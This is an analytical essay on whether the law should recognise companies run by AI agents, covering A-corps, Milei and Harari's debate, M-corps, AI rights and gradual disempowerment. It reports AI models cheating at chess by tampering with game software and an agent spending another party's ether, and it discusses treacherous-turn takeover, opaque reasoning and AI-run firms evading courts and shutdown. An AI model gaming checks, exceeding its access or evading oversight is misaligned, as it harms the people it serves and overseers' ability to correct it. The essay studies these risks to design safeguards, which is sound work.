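The supplier doesn't need to know how many AIs are involved, or whether today's agent is the same as yesterday's. The company can't get out of a signed order by blaming a subordinate AI, because the law would recognise only the company.

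An A-corp's owners would normally lose no more than their investment. Courts could make owners pay more if they had ordered the wrongdoing, used the company for fraud or given it too little capital. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability because it would encourage people to use A-corps, and because punishing an owner who couldn't have prevented the harm deters nobody. They would accept stricter rules if experience showed a need.

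The certificate works well for orders and payments, where the other side can refuse to deal with an agent that has none. It is much less useful for accidents and crimes, where the victim, such as the owner of a hacked network, has no chance to check for one. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary checks can't protect strangers, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car. They want laws that require agents to act through A-corps and require businesses to check that they do. Such laws would have the most effect on agents that need something from a legitimate business, such as a bank account or computing power. An agent that steals what it needs, like the OpenAI model that spent somebody else's test ether, could avoid the checks. If a thief stole an A-corp's master key, every order the thief signed would appear to come from the company.

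### Whether an A-corp would act as one agent

An A-corp provides thin identity by naming a human owner. To show that it also provides thick identity, Arbel and colleagues need to explain why a changing group of AIs would behave like one agent with steady goals.

Their main argument is that the manager has a reason to protect the A-corp's resources, because an agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and can't run at all without computing power. In their example, one AI wants to book a customer a flight to Istanbul, while a copy with different instructions wants to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul agent holds the master key. It might let the other agent research taxis to the airport, and give it more power only after it has proved reliable. A manager that handed over the master key too readily could lose all the A-corp's resources.

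Managers will sometimes misjudge other AIs, and Arbel and colleagues rely on selection among A-corps to deal with the results. If AIs with conflicting goals control the same A-corp, each will rush to spend the company's money before the others do, and the A-corp will go bankrupt. The A-corps that survive will tend to be those whose managers share a goal, and outsiders don't have to inspect the models to find out what that goal is.

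The resource argument depends on agents being good at protecting what they have. Claudius, the vending agent, had instructions to make a profit, but it cut its prices to zero when a journalist invented a company rule. Newer models are probably better at this. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change. But a model that responds to penalties in a prompt may not keep responding to them through months of real business.

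Selection is also slow, and victims may lose money before a badly run company fails. An owner can keep a failing A-corp solvent by adding money. More importantly, selection favours companies that stay solvent, and breaking the law can be profitable. A company that regularly cheats its customers without being caught might still be a coherent agent.

### How little capital weakens a fine

Suppose an A-corp can gain $30,000 by breaking the law. There is a 50% chance that somebody detects the breach and wins in court, and the fine would be $100,000. The company can't pay more than it has, so the expected penalty is

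*probability of detection × the lesser of the fine and the company's assets*

Here, "assets" means whatever a court can reach when it gives judgment. By then, the company may have spent the $30,000 or paid it to its owner.

| Assets a court can reach | Expected penalty | Expected result of breaking the law |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 50% × $100,000 = $50,000 | A loss of $20,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% × $60,000 = $30,000 | Nothing gained or lost |
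| $20,000 | 50% × $20,000 = $10,000 | A gain of $20,000 |

A company that cares only about money will obey the law in the top row but not in the bottom one. Doubling the fine to $200,000 would make no difference to the company with $20,000, because it already can't pay the original fine in full. Better policing would not be enough either, because even if detection were certain, the company would lose $20,000 and gain $30,000.

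The threat of closure could still deter the company. If it expected to earn another $50,000 and a court would shut it down, the expected penalty would rise to 50% × $70,000, or $35,000, and the breach would no longer pay. But the threat works only if the same owner and AI can't carry on the business through a new company. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage people from creating many of them.

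A minimum capital requirement would address the problem more directly. In this example it would have to exceed $60,000, and the company would have to keep the money where a court could seize it. The Delaware draft has capital rules for its AICs, whereas Arbel and colleagues rely mainly on courts to make owners pay when an A-corp has too little capital. Compulsory insurance could also protect victims, although it would weaken the deterrent unless the insurer charged riskier companies more.

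### An agent that values its goal more than its assets

The calculation also assumes that the agent wants to keep the company's money. Arbel and colleagues argue that it will, because it needs money to pursue any other goal. This argument is good when the agent has a continuing task, such as keeping a warehouse stocked, but it fails if a single act would complete the task.

Suppose an AI manager's overriding goal is to stop a rival's product launch next week, and it can do so by spreading a false story about contaminated coffee. A court might take all of the A-corp's assets a year later, but by then the launch would have failed and the manager would have no further use for them. The law can threaten a human fanatic with prison, but being switched off is no threat to an AI agent that has already achieved what it wanted. Arbel and colleagues list "catastrophic one-shot harms" among the objections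 they will address, but never reply to this one separately.

They come closest when they discuss the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly. An A-corp could help such an AI gather resources. They reply that the AI would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp makes those resources visible and lets courts confiscate them. They add that a lawful way to prosper would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps that profit from trade would have a reason to resist a rogue one. These replies are reasonable for an AI that is only slightly tempted to misbehave. But an AI hiding its plans could use the lawful route until it no longer needed it, and other A-corps would offer little protection if most of them ran on the same model and shared its flaws.

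Another objection is that the proposal treats software as if it had human desires and fears. Arbel and colleagues answer that if an agent reliably changes course when a plan becomes more expensive, penalties can influence it whether or not it feels anything. This answers the objection, but it makes their case depend on how agents behave, and they have only limited evidence about that.

They also consider the fear that successful A-corps would come to control much of the economy. They reply that the income from automation has to go to someone, quite possibly a few AI developers, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical industries. An A-corp would at least have a named human owner, unlike an "M-corp", which is what the critics Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre call an AI-run company with no accountable human. But an owner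 who left every decision to the AI would usually risk only the money they had invested.

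## Whether the law should recognise companies run by AI

A legislature could recognise AI-run companies by making the AI system a legal person, so that the software owned its own money. It could instead let software manage a company that people own, as the Delaware draft would, or allow a company with no human owner or manager. Public debate often confuses these options, even though some arguments for one are arguments against another.

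### Milei and the useful fiction

The best-known exchange is about companies with no people in them. On 4 June 2026, Milei announced the "non-human corporation" in the Financial Times. Buenos Aires Times (2026) quotes his promise to let AI develop "without the deadly hand of premature and poorly understood regulation".

According to a sympathetic commentary, *Law, Updated, Plus Machine* (2026), Milei's article began with the Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602. Limited liability capped investors' losses, which let the company raise capital on a new scale. Milei noted that critics at the time expected the rich to gamble with little at stake. He thinks American courts are now making the opposite mistake by treating DAOs as partnerships, as one did with bZx DAO. The companies he proposes could have human shareholders but wouldn't need them. They would also have to disclose their final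 beneficial owners, though it is unclear what a company without human owners would disclose.

Ajmechet and Danza's *Milei, Harari y las ficciones que construyeron el mundo* (2026) presents the debate as one about the fictions that built the world. On this view, the Dutch East India Company could be treated as an owner and a debtor in 1602 because doing so was useful, and nobody had to show that it could think. In the official statement *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), Milei explains that legal personhood gives an organisation its own assets and brings its legal relationships together. He argues that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, their victims have even more need of assets to claim against.

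But this legal fiction gives claimants someone to sue without ensuring that the defendant can pay. Chesterman points out that if a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell victims to claim from the car, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. Milei says he would rather have a claim on an AI company's assets than no protection, but those are rarely the only options. When the café's agent orders coffee today, the café owes the full price. If the café moved the agent into a separate company with €500 in it, the supplier would be less likely to collect. Milei's argument is stronger for software that acts for nobody, such as an agent whose founder has abandoned it, but there may be nobody left to register that software as a company.

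### Harari's objections

Harari replied in the Financial Times on 8 June. In the Italian version of the article, *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, Harari (2026) argues that legal personhood would give AI access to financial, economic and political systems. A non-human company could own property, hire people, sue them and donate to political campaigns, with AI making every decision.

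Harari cites a study by Palisade Research in which AI models played chess against a powerful program. When models from OpenAI and DeepSeek were losing, they often cheated by tampering with the game's software. Harari expects AI-run companies to be just as resourceful at finding legal loopholes, and thinks it would be hard to stop them breaking the law outright. Human executives care more about staying out of prison than about their companies' success, but that deterrent would not apply to an AI.

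Milei answers that people cheat too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the American energy firm Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron is an awkward example for him because there was a person to punish, and its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, spent about twelve years in custody.

Milei also sees a contradiction in Harari's argument. Harari says that punishment can't restrain an AI system, but also that the system might do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death for it. Milei replies that such a system should be more cautious than a human executive, who risks only prison.

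Both could be right about different companies. Suppose an illegal scheme has a 40% chance of earning €200,000 and a 60% chance of getting the company closed. A healthy company whose goal is to survive should refuse, because the scheme raises its risk of closure from almost nothing to 60%. But a company that will fail next month unless it finds €150,000 has no chance of surviving if it obeys the law and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The threat of bankruptcy therefore makes AI-run companies safer while they are solvent and more dangerous when they are about to fail.

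Harari's closing example is the Dutch East India Company, which conquered Jayakarta (now Jakarta) in 1619, burned the city, built Batavia in its place and governed an empire for its shareholders' benefit. He fears that a country that recognises AI-run companies could become "not a company state, but an AI state", as quoted in *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (The Irish Times, 2026). Milei replies that the Dutch state had given the company an army and the power to make treaties, neither of which an Argentine company would have. This answers the analogy well, but a company could still fund a campaign or sue its critics without an army.

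A legislature could let AI-run companies trade but ban them from politics. In the United States, the constitution might not allow such a ban. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court applied freedom of speech to corporations in *Citizens United* (2010), and religious freedom to privately held ones in 2014. However, the 2010 judgment described corporations as associations of citizens, so a court might decide that the judgment doesn't protect a company with no citizens in it.

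The Irish Times column accepts Harari's warning but complains that corporations already operate as non-human intelligences that pursue profit regardless of the harm to people. This is partly true, though a conventional company also contains people who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. Developers might train AI models to refuse harmful orders too, but if copies of one model filled every job, a single flaw in its judgement could affect every copy.

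### Companies that multiply

Milei expects AI to make starting a business cheaper, leading to more and smaller firms and less concentrated power. But more firms wouldn't necessarily make power less concentrated if one AI system can run thousands of them. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports on a December 2026 paper by Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute about what they call machine corporations, or M-corps.

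In their scenario, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files many court challenges at once, moves any assets a court could reach to sister companies, and creates new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a *Sybil attack*, in which one user operates many fake identities, except that here each identity is a real company with the right to sue. Yampolskiy (2018) had already warned in *Human Indignity* that artificial entities might hack the legal system.

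An M-corp has nobody for a court to imprison, so the worst it faces is a fine or dissolution. It can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, while the managers of a rival firm must also consider prison. Hoel and Aguirre therefore think M-corps look "tailor-made for anti-social work and skullduggery". Proving a crime would also be difficult, because the evidence of a company's intent would be in millions or even billions of documents of AI reasoning. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read.

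Parts of the scenario are plausible, but nobody has documented a group of companies like this. The flood of lawsuits is the least convincing part. In American federal courts, a company can appear only through a licensed lawyer, so the M-corps would need many human lawyers, and judges can punish lawyers for frivolous claims. Courts can also reverse transfers that a debtor made to cheat its creditors. They can recover a warehouse or a bank balance this way, but not cryptocurrency that only an AI agent can move.

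Prosecutors can still charge a person who sets up an M-corp to commit fraud. Human executives often escape prison too, as nearly all senior American bankers did after the 2008 financial crisis. M-corps would widen this existing gap in criminal accountability, most of all where no person intended the crime or where the founder has disappeared.

Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre want any company formed in a jurisdiction, or doing business there, to have at least one named person who really controls it and answers for its conduct. A national registry would give each AI agent an ID, like a car's number plate, that links it to a human supervisor. They would ban AI reasoning that people can't read, and would make developers of opaque agents carry more of the liability for harm. International standards against money laundering could also keep M-corps out of the banking system.

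They say they have not worked out how to stop people from accepting money to pose as the accountable human. A legal test for real control could be whether that person can see the accounts, stop the agent and replace it without the agent's help. A stand-in who had the passwords but never used them would still pass, so prosecutors would also need a way to punish people who take the job and then ignore it.

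Being able to read an AI's reasoning would help investigators, who could also use other AI systems to search the documents. However, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its decision.

### Visibility and the offshore argument

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez start from the claim that AI agents will trade whether or not legislators approve. They argue that a legal form makes an agent's conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable" and gives injured people a defined target for damages. If the United States does not provide a careful system, they expect the activity to move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of any court. They add that earlier types of company, such as the public benefit corporation, were controversial at first but are now common.

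However, a legal form doesn't provide much visibility by itself. An M-corp in the Marshall Islands would have one, and so would an American shell company with an unknown owner. Under the Delaware draft, visibility would come from the records, disclosures and supervision. A legislature could require all of these from ordinary companies that use AI agents, without creating a new type of company or protecting its owner from liability.

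The offshore argument has some force against a complete ban. A developer who would follow reasonable rules may leave if there is no lawful way to operate, and the state then loses the tax and the records. But a voluntary scheme like Delaware's mainly attracts businesses willing to accept supervision. Someone who wants to cheat customers anonymously can still go offshore.

An offshore company still needs customers, and usually banks, computing power or suppliers, and governments can regulate those businesses at home. This makes moving offshore less attractive to founders, who LoPucki worried would register wherever the rules were weakest. Hoel and Aguirre's banking proposal relies on this kind of domestic regulation, although they admit they don't know how far one jurisdiction could go in restricting companies formed in another.

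### Whether rights for AI could make people safer

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider artificial general intelligence, meaning human-level systems that form and carry out their own long-term plans. They expect such systems to have, by default, goals that people do not share. They argue that under present law, people and these systems would each be safer if they destroyed or permanently disempowered the other first, even though fighting would leave both worse off.

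This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The numbers in the following table are invented. The first number in each cell is the result for people and the second is the result for the AI.

| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

People get more by attacking whether the AI attacks (1 instead of 0) or not (5 instead of 3). The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1 each. A promise of peace doesn't help much, because neither side faces a penalty for breaking it. *Beyond Control*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, describes such a peace as liable to collapse after the slightest shift in the balance of power.

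Salib and Goldstein's solution is to give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. People and AIs could then make many small, profitable trades, and each side would have something to lose by attacking. Suppose trade is worth 1 a year to each side for ten years. Peace would then bring each side 3 + 10 = 13, while attacking a peaceful partner would still bring 5. Each side should therefore keep the peace unless it thinks the other is more than about 89% likely to attack.

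The result depends on how much people can offer in trade. If trade were worth only 0.1 a year, peace would bring 4 and attacking would again bring 5. An AI system that could do nearly everything more cheaply than people might still find a few things worth buying from them, but it might prefer to have their land and energy. Salib discusses the scope for such trade in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025). In the article, Salib and Goldstein concede that these rights "are not a panacea". They also consider placing legal duties directly on AIs, and regard the rights as a necessary first step towards those duties.

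Their argument offers little support for the Delaware draft. The AI agent that manages an AIC owns nothing, and the profits go to the company's owner, so the agent would gain no stake in peaceful trade. Milei's company without human shareholders fits the argument better, because the software could decide how to use profits that no person had a right to take out. But it would also be hardest to find a person to hold responsible for such a company. A government would have to decide whether it worries more about an AI system with nothing to lose or an AI-run company with no human owner.

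### Why state bans on AI personhood may not apply

Some American states have banned legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law provides that artificial intelligence, along with animals, objects and parts of the environment, "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". Under Utah's 2024 law, government bodies may not "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, plants, weather or astronomical objects, among other things. Markovic counts at least four states with such bans.

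These laws would prevent Idaho or Utah from treating a language model as the owner of a bank account. But an AI-run company, such as one set up using Bayern's method, is itself the legal person and owns the account, even if software controls the spending. *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*, a forum post, calls this "legal personhood by proxy".

North Dakota's 2023 definition of a person excludes artificial intelligence but includes organisations, regardless of who or what runs them. A judge could still treat the exclusion of AI as a sign that the legislature wanted people in charge, and refuse to enforce an agreement that put software in control. The argument for refusing would be stronger against a company with no people in it than against one with an active human owner, because the first looks much more like a way to avoid the exclusion.

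A state that wants to prohibit AI-run companies would do better to regulate who can manage them. Some states already require a corporation's directors to be natural persons. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company. This ban would cover a company like Delaware's AIC, but not one whose human director approves whatever the software recommends.

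### Losing control while formally in charge

In their 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment", Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower danger. They argue that economies and governments have served people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do most of the work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Competition makes it hard to keep people involved, because a firm that does so may lose business to cheaper rivals. People would keep their votes, shares and job titles, but these would gradually stop affecting what happens, without any AI system having to seize power.

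The café's owner might check the agent's orders less and less, as the officials did in the company registry example. The owner could still dismiss the agent, but after a year they might no longer know the suppliers or how the prices work, so dismissing it could mean closing the café.

Kolt notes that AI agents can already draft legislation and interpret contracts, and he expects them to help shape the rules that govern AI agents. He hopes that people and agents can change the law together in a way that preserves human autonomy.

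Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example of the danger, although it used simple arithmetic instead of AI. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared welfare recipients' reported fortnightly earnings with averages based on their annual income. When the figures didn't match, it often claimed debts that people didn't owe, affecting more than 400,000 people. Ministers and senior officials remained formally in charge, but the scheme had removed much of the checking that staff used to do.

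Robodebt is also evidence for the other side, because people challenged the debts in court, the government stopped using the method and repaid the money, and a royal commission investigated. But this correction depended on victims receiving a letter and knowing it was wrong. If a company slowly drifts away from what its owner wants, there may be no such letter to alert anyone.

People have kept control in trials of AI-run businesses so far. Anthropic's staff took back the vending business when Claudius announced the wrong chief executive, and Andon Labs made the final decision to dismiss a worker. Argentina's government revised its bill after weeks of public objections. These examples are encouraging, but the trials were small and short, and their organisers were watching for trouble. Owners have long delegated the running of companies. Most shareholders in large companies have never run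 them, yet they still receive dividends and sometimes replace the management.

The evidence about competition is thinner. In *Looking back from 2041*, a forum post written as an imaginary history, companies that automate slowly go out of business in the 2030s because they can't match their rivals' prices. To test that prediction, researchers would need to follow real companies for years, recording how often owners overrule their agents and whether the companies that keep people involved lose customers. Gradual disempowerment is a reasonable worry with a plausible cause, but nobody yet knows how fast it would happen or whether people would notice in time.

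Hoel and Aguirre's accountable human would not necessarily prevent an agent from being left in charge, since a person can have real control and stop using it. One possible remedy is to make the agent's authority expire every few months unless the owner reviews a sample of its decisions and renews that authority. Busy owners might approve the renewal without reading anything, but if they did nothing, the agent would at least stop rather than stay in charge.

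### Where each safeguard would act

The proposals differ in when they would affect a company:

| Stage | Proposed safeguards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | A committee admits each company, or the law requires a human with real control | Founders can register elsewhere or hire a stand-in |
| Acting | An agent registry, readable reasoning, or the signed certificates of an A-corp | An agent that steals or hacks doesn't need anyone to accept its ID |
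| Holding assets | Minimum capital, and banks that refuse companies with no accountable human | The company can keep its money in a private wallet |
| Being sued | The company can be a defendant, and developers of opaque agents carry more liability | The company may have no money, and the developer may be abroad |
| Being dissolved | A court or regulator closes the company | The software can carry on through another company |

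Checks made when a company is founded can prevent harm before it starts, but that is when officials know least about what the agent will do. A committee might sensibly approve a coffee business whose agent later starts speculating on ether. Checks on the agent's actions continue for as long as the company trades, if suppliers and banks have a reason to carry them out. A supplier will check the register if it can't enforce an order from an unregistered agent, but may not bother if it is paid in advance.

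A fine or court award achieves little if the company has no assets a court can seize, and closing the company does not repay its creditors. A reserve in a bank account would therefore help the café's supplier more than a detailed record of the agent's reasoning would. Someone whose injury costs far more than the reserve would also need insurance or a claim against the owner or developer.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI systems in corporate form raise no special problem about shutdown, because the state's power to dissolve a company it created is already an off-switch. Dissolution does end the company's right to start new business or sign a new lease, but the model that managed the company may still be running on a rented server, perhaps with the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet. Blycha and colleagues consider the ability to enforce meaningful consequences the most important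 feature of legal personhood, and for an AI-run company that ability depends partly on who can stop the software.

The case for recognising a company run by AI is reasonable if a human owner can shut down its agent and the company has enough money within a court's reach. The case is much weaker if the company has no human owner or manager. After dissolving such a company, a court would have to find whoever runs the servers to stop the agent, and any other copy of the agent could keep operating.
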